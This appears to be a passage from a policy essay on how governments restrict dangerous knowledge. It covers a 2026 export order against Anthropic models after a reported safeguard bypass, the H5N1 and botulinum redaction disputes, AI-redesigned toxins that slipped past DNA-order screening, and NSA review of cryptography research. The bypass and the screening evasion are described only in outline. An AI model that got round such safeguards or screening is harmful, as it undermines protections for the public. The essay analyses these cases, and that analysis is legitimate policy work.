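| Possible export | Whom a licence rule would restrict | Main difficulty |
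|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who can reach them, and anyone who receives a copy | Ordinary customers never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign customers who seek certain technical help | The letter named the models, not particular answers |
| Use of the running model | Every foreign customer | BIS has not treated remote use of software as an export |

The law applies most naturally to the model weights, because a foreign engineer who obtains them has clearly received technology. A licence rule for weights alone would not have affected ordinary customers.

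A more inventive argument treats dangerous answers as exports. The Regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and instructions for running a cyberattack tool might qualify. Rozenshtein made this argument before the letter was public. After Bloomberg published the letter, the Harvard Law Review pointed out that Lutnick had imposed the requirement on the models themselves and had not specified which controlled items their answers might help someone make.

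That leaves remote use, where the bureau's own past positions weaken its case. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it concluded that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied for years on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when Mayer Brown wrote about the case on 30 June 2026. In a 2016 rule, the bureau added that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, because nothing has yet been revealed.

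The treatment of ordinary software suggests the same conclusion. The rule on deemed exports covers source code, which programmers write and people can read, but excludes object code, which computers run and people mostly cannot read. Object code is excluded even though a determined engineer can recover some source code from it. A customer of an AI service sees neither the model's code nor its weights.

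The department's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a vast number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. The argument is that if enough use can reproduce part of the model, use is a kind of release. Harvard Law Review answers that source code can also be recovered from object code, though laboriously, and the Regulations do not treat that possibility as a release. Distillation may be much easier, which would weaken the comparison. Even then, the risk of distillation would justify limits on mass querying more readily than a ban on a single question.

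In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the bureau lacks this authority now. The bill is only modest evidence of that, since a bill can also confirm an existing power, but it is consistent with the advisory opinions.

Rozenshtein called the order's legal basis "plausible" but doubted that it justified a ban on all foreign access. That seems about right, since the department could make a respectable case for requiring licences before foreigners handled the weights. It had a much weaker case for cutting off ordinary users, the part of the order that took the models offline.

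The department had other ways to proceed. A Biden administration rule issued in January 2025 had put some model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could instead identify the technical features that worried it and then publish a control under 0Y521, a temporary category for new technologies. Such a control could take effect quickly and would apply to every developer whose model had those features.

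### Kessler's defence

S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, defended the order in July at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the order. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, adding that the department had acted on its evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

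When asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, Kessler said that such assessments took place elsewhere in the department, and cited its AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly prompted the order. They might still have judged the remaining risk too high, because a strong safeguard can fail and the model was very capable. A published summary of the evaluation that left out the bypass would have let others judge whether this was the reasoning.

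Kessler also said that the order did not need review by other agencies. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but the bureau does not "necessarily" consult them in the same way before sending an is-informed letter. This explanation covers licensing but does not address section 4817, which requires several departments to help identify an emerging technology before the Secretary controls it.

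Some committee members worried more about the method than the decision. Jayapal saw a risk of ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies rather than pay for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

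Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked Kessler how the government could compel the next AI company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the president's executive order of 2 June. That order had set up a voluntary review of new models, so his answer amounted to a threat against companies that declined it. The threat may help officials secure cooperation, but the letter's legal purpose was to stop diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a company's refusal to join a voluntary programme is weak evidence of that risk.

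The order also raised suspicions about the government's motive. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put the company on a national security blacklist. A federal judge has since found that the blacklisting was unlawful retaliation. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. This does not prove that the Commerce Department was also retaliating. Officials could have answered the suspicion by showing that they had tested competing models against the same standard, but they had not published one.

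### Questions from Congress

Within a week of the order, four members of the House, two from each party, had sent Lutnick twelve questions about this in a letter dated 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the process in section 4817, what evidence supported a risk of military-intelligence use, and whether other models, including ones anyone could download, had the same capability. They also asked when officials had first raised the problem with Anthropic, whether the company had been given a chance to fix it, what would end the restriction, and who would decide. They requested a reply by 26 June.

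Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House and several departments about the restrictions on 3 August (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). The restrictions were no longer in force, so the senators asked mainly about future cases. They wanted a public process with notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, time limits and an appeal. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated bypass from a capability that creates an unacceptable risk, and how officials would ensure that developers with comparable models were treated consistently.

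The senators also asked what legal authority officials have to request changes to a company's model, perhaps informally, while an export control is in prospect, and how the government records such requests under public records laws. A licence requirement leaves a letter, but if a company agrees by telephone to make its model refuse more requests, there may be no document for a court, a committee or a historian to find.

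The senators argued that unpredictable orders would push customers towards Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order. The rise is weak evidence that customers had switched, but a business that lost its main AI supplier on a Friday evening would have reason to arrange a second one.

The House members offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting if necessary, and the senators asked for an unclassified reply with a classified annex. Since neither group demanded that the government publish hazardous details, the need to protect a bypass technique was no reason to withhold the legal basis or the criteria from Congress.

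### The price of withdrawal

Lutnick's letter of 30 June, as reported in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), lists three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models, and to inform the government of malicious activity. In return, the bureau ended the licence requirement but reserved the right to impose one again if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

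The June order concerned two models and one reported fault, but the second commitment in the settlement gives the government a say in how Anthropic releases later models. Under the Invention Secrecy Act, an agency that drops a secrecy order cannot keep control over the inventor's next invention. Here, the department dropped a legally doubtful licence requirement in exchange for promises that it would otherwise have needed a new rule or statute to obtain.

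Anthropic said its new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Fable 5 passes these to an older model. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for joint research. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant bypasses and to show them its misuse reports before publishing them.

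It is unclear how many of these promises the government could treat as conditions. The letter contains only the three general commitments, and Spencer Fane noted in mid-July that their specific terms had not been disclosed. Spencer Fane also found no criteria for restoring the licence requirement and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic therefore has to guess what would count as a breach, and its safest course is to agree to whatever officials ask.

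To avoid another dispute, Anthropic has proposed a common scale for the severity of a bypass, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's tests, the June bypass would score low on the first measure because other models could already do the same. The companies that would benefit from low scores are writing the scale, so the government would need to set or at least check the thresholds. But even a rough scale would have given both sides specific criteria to argue about in June, beyond whether the fault was serious.

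Customers had no part in the settlement, although many had lost a service they depended on. Spencer Fane advises customers to use their contracts to have AI suppliers confirm that no is-informed letter is pending against their models and promise to tell customers promptly if one arrives. Suppliers can make this promise only because they are generally free to disclose such a letter, unlike recipients of national security letters.

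## Redaction and restricted access in biology

American officials have no equivalent of a patent secrecy order for an unclassified biology paper that looks dangerous, so they usually ask the authors and the journal to withhold details. But vaccine makers, hospitals and other laboratories may need the same details that an attacker would want, so someone has to decide who may see them and find a lawful way to share them.

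### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. In 2011 scientists did not know whether it could evolve to spread easily among mammals. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin each produced altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human influenza. Fouchier announced his result in general terms at a conference in Malta that September. He submitted a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted one to *Nature*.

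The US government, which had funded both studies, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but omit details that would let someone reproduce the viruses. MDedge, a medical news service, reported that the board was concerned about the methods sections. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board wanted to warn health officials that H5N1 could become a pandemic threat, but not to give anyone the means to make it one.

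The board could only advise. The editor of *Science* said the journal would cooperate only if the government had a plan for giving the omitted details to responsible scientists who asked for them. In January 2012 leading influenza researchers agreed to pause similar experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

Officials never found a workable way to share the details selectively. The board mentioned "complex questions", many of them legal, but did not list them. Export controls and public records law raise two obvious ones. American export rules exempt research that scientists intend to publish openly, but details deliberately held back may lose that exemption. Sending them to a laboratory in Vietnam or Egypt could then require a licence. If a federal agency kept the details, anyone could request them under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency would need a legal ground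 to refuse.

Restricting access also posed a diplomatic problem. H5N1 was circulating mainly in Asia and Egypt, and those countries supplied the virus samples that other countries used to track it. Under an American list of approved recipients, the United States would have decided which of them could see research on a virus that was killing their citizens. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, participants favored publishing both papers in full after a delay over releasing redacted versions immediately.

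### The vote of March 2012

The authors presented further data at the February meeting and then revised their manuscripts. The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March, questioned both authors and received a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

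The majority no longer thought that the papers would enable misuse in the near term. They read the revised data as showing that the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They still wanted Fouchier's paper to leave out any additional information that would enable someone to build a virus with both properties.

The board's majority had also become more convinced of the benefits of publication. Knowing which mutations mattered could help laboratories recognise a dangerous strain in birds or pigs and help governments choose vaccines to stockpile. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka said he thought this had changed the board's mind, because his team had been able to explain how few changes separated circulating viruses from one that could spread among ferrets.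 The majority also feared that other countries would become less willing to cooperate if the United States appeared to be withholding useful health information.

Based on Fouchier's data, the six dissenters thought that his altered viruses spread through the air and appeared to be as harmful as the original strain, and that the paper would therefore directly enable misuse. They considered Kawaoka's paper less dangerous because his team had used less virulent strains.

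The dissenters also doubted that the benefits would come soon. Viruses in nature might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, and watching for the published mutations could then distract laboratories from more important ones. They considered existing surveillance too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

The disagreement was partly factual. Eighteen experts who had read the same manuscripts and questioned the same authors could not agree on how harmful one of the viruses was. Outsiders were less able to judge because some of the evidence was classified or unpublished. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, reported in *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* that the board said new evidence of the work's value for surveillance had influenced its decision, but did not elaborate.

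The vote is weak evidence that redaction was wrong in principle. Without a way to share the details selectively, redaction would have kept them from health officials as well as attackers, which made full publication look better. Both the majority and the dissenters said there was a critical need for a way to share sensitive results with people who had a legitimate use for them.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online in early May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The dispute had delayed publication by about half a year. In that time the two teams clarified the most important point, whether the airborne viruses were also highly lethal, so the delay had some value even though the board abandoned the redactions. A much longer delay would have been harder to defend. The board noted that both teams had used well-known techniques and that other laboratories would probably attempt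 similar work, so it may not have taken long for someone else to rediscover the results.

The board concluded that reviewers should look for such problems early in a project instead of waiting for a finished manuscript. The government had adopted this approach on 29 March, the first day of the meeting, with a policy requiring federal agencies to review the risks of research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

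### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed permission from the Dutch government. The American debate had surprised Dutch officials, who saw export law as the only tool they had. They told him that he needed a licence to send his manuscript to *Science* because doing so would count as exporting dual-use technology under European Union rules. No European government had previously required a licence to submit a scientific paper to a foreign journal.

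Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence. If he had sent the manuscript without one, he might have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He eventually applied under protest. Henk Bleker, the minister responsible for foreign trade, granted the licence on 27 April 2012, four weeks after the American board's vote.

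Erasmus Medical Center went to court because it objected to the principle that scientists should need an export permit to publish. The European rules exempt basic scientific research, and Fouchier questioned whether they covered his work at all. On 20 September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. DutchNews' *‘Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit’* (2013) reports that the judges held that publishing without a permit would have broken European law against the spread of biological weapons. Fouchier said he was "stunned". The ruling meant that similar H5N1 studies in the Netherlands would also need permits.

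The medical centre appealed, and in the summer of 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling. It held that the lower court should not have heard the case, because Fouchier had applied for and received a licence, which left nothing to resolve. The appeal court did not decide whether he had been free to publish without one, so a scientist with a similar paper still could not be sure whether the exemption for basic research applied. The only certain way to find out was to publish without a licence and risk prosecution.

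In both the Dutch demand and the June 2026 order to Anthropic, officials used export law, which legislators wrote mainly for shipments, to control information they had no other way to control. Both governments then gave permission before a court could decide whether the law covered such information. But Fouchier knew exactly which document needed a licence, and the public knew about the demand throughout.

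### Botulinum type H

In the H5N1 dispute, officials asked for redactions. In the botulinum case of 2013, described briefly earlier, the discoverers volunteered them.

The California Department of Public Health had found an unusual strain of *Clostridium botulinum*, the bacterium that causes botulism, in an infant with the disease. The strain made two toxins, one of a known type and one that seemed to be new. Scientists had identified seven types, A to G, the last in 1970, and doctors had antitoxins for all seven. In the department's tests, the available antitoxins did not work against the new toxin, which the team called type H.

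After consulting several federal agencies, the team published its discovery in October 2013 without the toxin's genetic sequence. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally required authors to put such sequences in a public database but made an exception.

In June 2015, as CIDRAP reported, scientists from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the University of Wisconsin showed that a combination of type A and type B antitoxins completely blocked the strain's toxins in mice and in cultured nerve cells. The government had already licensed an antitoxin product containing both. The supposed type H was a hybrid of types A and F, and the type A antitoxin neutralised it.

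Susan Maslanka of the CDC, who led the study, suggested that the Californian team had used an older military antitoxin that might have lost potency, though she called this a guess. Later research did not entirely settle the matter. *Immunological Characterization and Neutralizing Ability of Monoclonal Antibodies Directed Against Botulinum Neurotoxin Type H* found that existing antitoxins worked only in very large amounts relative to the toxin and argued for stronger ones. In later tests on the purified toxin, available antitoxins again neutralised it.

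About 14 months passed before scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence in December 2014, and about 20 before the CDC group published its antitoxin results. The antitoxin tests would have taken months even if the sequence had been public, so secrecy does not account for all of this time. Testing an antitoxin requires the toxin itself, and approved laboratories could obtain the strain under the federal rules for dangerous pathogens.

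However, the sequence would have helped them choose what to test. It showed that part of the toxin closely resembled type A, which would have suggested trying a strong type A antitoxin. Paul Keim, a geneticist who had chaired the NSABB, wrote in a commentary that sharing the sequence confidentially would have greatly helped the teams working on countermeasures. Instead, other scientists had to sequence the toxin again.

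Keim also thought that other laboratories should have received the strain sooner, perhaps before the first papers came out. He warned that it would be unethical to obstruct rival researchers for personal, professional or commercial reasons. The California department replied that it did not usually identify agents of this kind and had chosen to proceed carefully. There is no public evidence that it was protecting its own research, but anyone who controls access to their own discovery has an incentive to do so, and outsiders can't easily tell caution from self-interest.

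No patient is known to have gone without treatment because of the delay. The measurable harm was duplicated work and a year and a half in which doctors and emergency planners had reason to believe there was a poison with no antidote. The secrecy probably had little benefit. If the government already had a working antitoxin in its stockpile, it did not need time to develop one.

The Californian team could not have known this in 2013. It was reasonable to withhold the sequence at first, but a mistake to withhold it from nearly everyone. Keim praised the team's sense of responsibility and the journal's decision to print the warning without the sequence. He proposed that a third party with no stake in the research should hold such data, or that any restriction should have an end date.

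### Who may see the protein-design data

A project at Microsoft later adopted much of what Keim had proposed. It concerned the software that many DNA manufacturers use to check whether a customer has ordered part of a known toxin or virus. AI tools can now redesign a protein so that the software might not recognise its sequence, even though the protein may still do the same thing.

The project began with preparations for a workshop in October 2023. Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, his colleague Bruce Wittmann, and the biochemist David Baker used AI to design altered versions of the toxin ricin on a computer. They submitted the sequences to four DNA companies, and nearly all the sequences passed screening, according to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. At the workshop, an official from the National Security Council read their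 paper and advised them not to distribute it.

The team treated the problem like a software flaw, telling the makers of the screening tools privately and working with them on repairs before publishing. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Science* two years after the workshop. It reported that the upgraded tools detected, on average, about 97% of the altered sequences most likely to work as toxins.

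This was a good case for temporary secrecy, because the team had already told the few organisations that could fix the gap. But two years was a long time to rely on nobody else noticing it. The design tools were public, and anyone using them for the same purpose could have found it too.

Some sequences still escape detection after the repair, and some of the data and code could help people find them. The paper therefore describes the problem and the results, while the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds the hazardous data and code. Researchers call this managed access. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for it.

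Any researcher may apply to IBBIS for access. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they intend to do with the material, and a committee of biosecurity experts checks that they are genuine and have a legitimate purpose. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, from summaries to the working software, so an applicant who needs only a summary doesn't receive the code. Successful applicants sign an agreement that restricts use and disclosure. IBBIS may release material to the public once it is no longer dangerous, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

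| | H5N1, 2011–12 | Botulinum type H, 2013 | Protein design, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed withholding | A government advisory board | The discoverers, after consulting agencies | The discoverers, after an official's warning |
| What they withheld | Methods and other details | The toxin's genetic sequence | Some data and code |
| How others could get it | No mechanism | Vetted laboratories could get the strain, but not the sequence | By applying to IBBIS |
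| How it ended | Publication in 2012 | Publication of the sequence in December 2014 | No fixed end date |

This avoids some of the obstacles that defeated selective sharing in 2012. IBBIS is not an American government agency, so nobody can use the Freedom of Information Act to demand its files. Its committee can approve a scientist in any country without appearing to act for the US government, although export law could still apply to a particular transfer. The material also has fewer urgent users. Screening companies need it, but health ministries don't need it during an outbreak, as they might have needed the H5N1 mutations.

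IBBIS fits Keim's idea of a neutral third party fairly well, although Tessa Alexanian, one of the paper's lead authors, worked there. That is less of a problem than having the discoverers judge their rivals' applications. Keim also suggested setting a date by which the data must become public. This would be a useful addition, because a custodian will be blamed for releasing a dangerous file too early, but few people will notice if it releases a harmless one too late. If the committee published how many applicants it approved and refused each year, and how long it took, outsiders could judge whether access works in practice.

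In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose a similar system of tiers for AI tools that could help someone engineer a pathogen. They argue that managed access also provides a basis for overseeing how people use a tool. This is an advantage over managed access to data, because a developer that keeps a tool on its own servers can see what an approved user asks for and withdraw access, whereas IBBIS cannot recall a file it has already sent.

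### American policy since May 2025

The US government has moved from managing dangerous results towards refusing to fund the research that produces them. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful in specified ways. The National Institutes of Health stopped accepting applications for such research within days.

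*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, sets out the detailed rules. It replaces the 2024 policy on dual-use research and its predecessors, including the one officials introduced during the H5N1 dispute.

| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function | Prohibited |
| Potentially dangerous gain-of-function | Allowed if a review body finds that it does not meet the definition of dangerous |
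| Research involving countries or institutions "of concern" | Prohibited |
| Other risky research abroad | Allowed after an assessment of the threat and of local oversight |

Research counts as dangerous if it could significantly harm society and it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. The harm can include an information hazard, so reviewers may consider what an attacker could learn from the results as well as what might escape from the laboratory.

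Scientists must assess whether their own proposed research is dangerous and attest to their conclusion in writing. The review body can audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which scientists reported no danger. If a funded project unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the lead scientist must stop it and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years.

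Federal agencies set up the new review body, and officials sit on it alongside outside experts, although it is called "independent third-party." It should normally make a recommendation within 90 days. It must name its members and publish an annual report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive details. Patent secrecy has no comparable report on reviewers' decisions.

The policy covers publication in much less detail. A project's plan for reducing risk, made before the work starts, may include warning a journal before submitting a manuscript. If a journal asks, authors must describe any restrictions that were a condition of their funding. Journals "should consider" special review procedures, but the government cannot make them adopt any. Institutions must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, but the policy does not specify who decides which information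 would do so or how an author could object.

Under the new rules, the H5N1 experiments would probably be ineligible for American funding, because both teams altered how the virus spread. That would avoid a dispute over redaction, but it would also mean never learning whether H5N1 could spread among mammals. Losing American funding would not stop a laboratory that had other funding, and Fouchier's laboratory was in the Netherlands.

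The rules would have given the Californian team little guidance, since the botulinum strain came from a patient and nobody had made it more dangerous. They also do not prohibit work like Microsoft's. Purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, remains eligible for funding unless it involves a country or institution of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House chose to monitor AI in biology through a group of agencies instead of banning funding for it. So researchers and journals are still mainly the ones who decide how to handle a hazardous result that exists only on a computer, which is the easiest kind to copy.

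Scientists have criticised the policy's breadth. The American Society for Microbiology warned that stopping the research it covers would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Some scientists who favour tighter regulation also worry that the vague wording will make it harder to tell which studies the government will support, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The old policies relied on lists of pathogens, which could miss a new threat but let researchers check whether their work was covered. A cautious university that could lose five years of funding may well stop work that the review body would have allowed.

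Detailed guidance could reduce this uncertainty. The policy required agencies to issue guidance to institutions within 120 days, by mid-November 2026, and to write the new terms into grants and contracts by January 2027. The May 2025 suspension of potentially dangerous research continues until the guidance and the review system are in place. The rules do not cover private research without federal support, but an institution that takes any federal life-science money must report its privately funded gain-of-function work each year.

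### Screening orders for DNA

The government can also make published knowledge harder to use. A published genetic sequence is less dangerous if suppliers refuse to make the DNA for suspicious customers. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will eventually require scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a DNA sequence. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy will be fully enforced from October 2027 but does not cover privately funded buyers.

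Screening replaces one secret with another, the identity of suppliers with weak checks, which would help an attacker. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a strategy from the funder Sentinel Bio, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) make "strategic ambiguity" one of their goals for 2030. They want public information to leave enough doubt that a criminal cannot easily identify a supplier that would fill a dangerous order. But honest customers and legislators can't identify that supplier either, so it has less reason to improve.

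Under the November policy, the Department of Health and Human Services will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Customers can then choose a supplier that meets the standard, while an attacker cannot assume that every unlisted company has weak checks. This ambiguity will shrink as more companies join the list, and if nearly every careful supplier is on it, attackers will have an obvious reason to try the few companies that are not.

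## Government review of cryptography research

Facts about encryption are harder to contain than the names of DNA suppliers with weak checks. Few people are in a position to discover those names, but anyone with enough skill can work out the mathematics of encryption independently. The National Security Agency (NSA) has nevertheless tried twice to restrain civilian research on codes. In the late 1970s it wanted to read academics' papers before publication, and in the autumn of 2026 it asked AI companies to stop looking for weaknesses in the codes that protect the internet.

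### Meyer's letter

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met communicate secretly over an open line. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), drawing on participants' recollections and a declassified NSA history, found that the agency regarded the technique as classified, even though it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had invented it without access to secret material.

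In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, an engineering society that had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that publishing articles on encryption might break the rules on arms exports, and that the authors and the society could face prosecution. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became the agency's director that summer, denied that the NSA had tried to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted alone.

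Hellman had already tried to avoid a conflict by asking NSA staff which topics to leave alone, but they would not say. Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, now advised that neither the executive order on classification nor the Atomic Energy Act prevented publication. But the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, read broadly, could treat giving a talk as exporting arms, though a prosecution might fail on free speech grounds. Schwartz added that Stanford would defend Hellman in court but could not go to jail in his place.

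Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers. Schwartz advised against it because a long court case would be harder on a student than on a tenured professor. On 10 October Hellman gave both talks while the students stood on the stage. The government took no action. Meyer's letter had no official standing and its legal basis was doubtful, and its only effect on the talks was the change of speaker.

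Meyer's reading of the law did have some basis in practice. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), officials used export restrictions on technical data to limit what researchers presented at open meetings in the United States, because foreigners might attend.

### Inman's case for restraint

Inman went to California to find out why academics cared about codes. He later said that the only buyers of encryption outside governments at the time were drug dealers. The Stanford researchers explained that businesses would soon need to protect their computers and that the government would not do it for them.

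Inman still thought publication dangerous, and in 1979 he began to argue this in public. He warned that unrestrained discussion would damage the NSA's ability to read foreign communications and protect American ones. In Wallerstein's account of the reasoning, foreign governments could adopt published methods that the NSA would struggle to break, or learn from published research that their existing codes were weak. Such research might also expose weaknesses in American codes, which the government was slow to replace. In 1982 some of its machines dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing equipment to last until 2030.

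Inman's best argument was that equipment was replaced slowly, so a single paper could do damage for decades. But civilian systems needed protection too. Wallerstein points out that foreign agents might cause economic chaos by tampering with commercial data, so too much secrecy about cryptography could also harm national security.

Inman first sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. The NSA's history describes the bill as "dead on arrival", because Congress and the Carter administration both wanted to reduce the Pentagon's control over commerce. According to NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, a National Security Council subcommittee asked the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce in December 1979 to propose a national policy instead.

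The NSA also had some influence over research grants. From 1977 the National Science Foundation sent it cryptography proposals for comment but kept the final decision. In 1980 Inman objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, who with Adi Shamir had invented RSA, a widely used form of public-key encryption. He wrote that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that both researchers talk to the NSA about funding. Adleman feared that NSA money would lead to classification.

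The foundation funded both Adleman and Rivest. Adleman's grant required him to report any results that might need classification and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to these terms and negotiated different ones. Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, compared the moment to the arrival of government controls in physics at Los Alamos. Mathematicians had previously been free of such controls.

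### Voluntary review, 1981

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. The group considered and rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary.

In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial in which authors would send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or accept the advice.

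The only dissenter was George Davida, whose invention had been under a patent secrecy order in 1978. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge of working systems, and that a voluntary scheme could be the first step towards a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found security concerns in two of them. Wallerstein reports that both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction but does not record what the authors changed, if anything. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so the scheme was reaching a good part of it. But the low number of objections is weak evidence that the scheme prevented harm, because an author with an alarming result could choose not to submit it.

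The NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, might still be published, and it expected such papers to become more likely as private companies entered the field. It also disliked reviewing manuscripts that journals already had.

The reviews continued for about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the system "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. A few dozen academics who mostly knew one another could cooperate informally with one agency, but this became impractical once whole industries depended on encryption.

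The NSA lost less intelligence than Inman had feared, because foreign governments and companies adopted strong encryption more slowly than he had expected. Decades later, he said that if he faced the same decision again, he would want to know how quickly the researchers could make their systems available to protect companies as well as the government.

The NSA had also weakened civilian encryption less visibly. In the 1970s it pressed IBM to shorten the keys in the Data Encryption Standard, which banks and other businesses used, from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the final standard had 1/256 as many as the original design. In 1979 Inman publicly called accusations that the agency had tampered with the standard "totally false". Corrigan-Gibbs considers this misleading at best, given the documents the government has since declassified.

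### What the AI models found

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published AI-assisted research on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. These standards specify encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers, which could eventually defeat older public-key methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic showed the work to outside cryptographers and the government before publishing it. The company said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

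The findings that alarmed the NSA were different, and the companies have not published them. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies said the flaws did not affect the post-quantum standards issued by NIST, the government's standards institute, and were not an immediate threat to the public.

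According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Google had also reported unexpectedly fast progress, though to a lesser extent. None of the three companies had broken the encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

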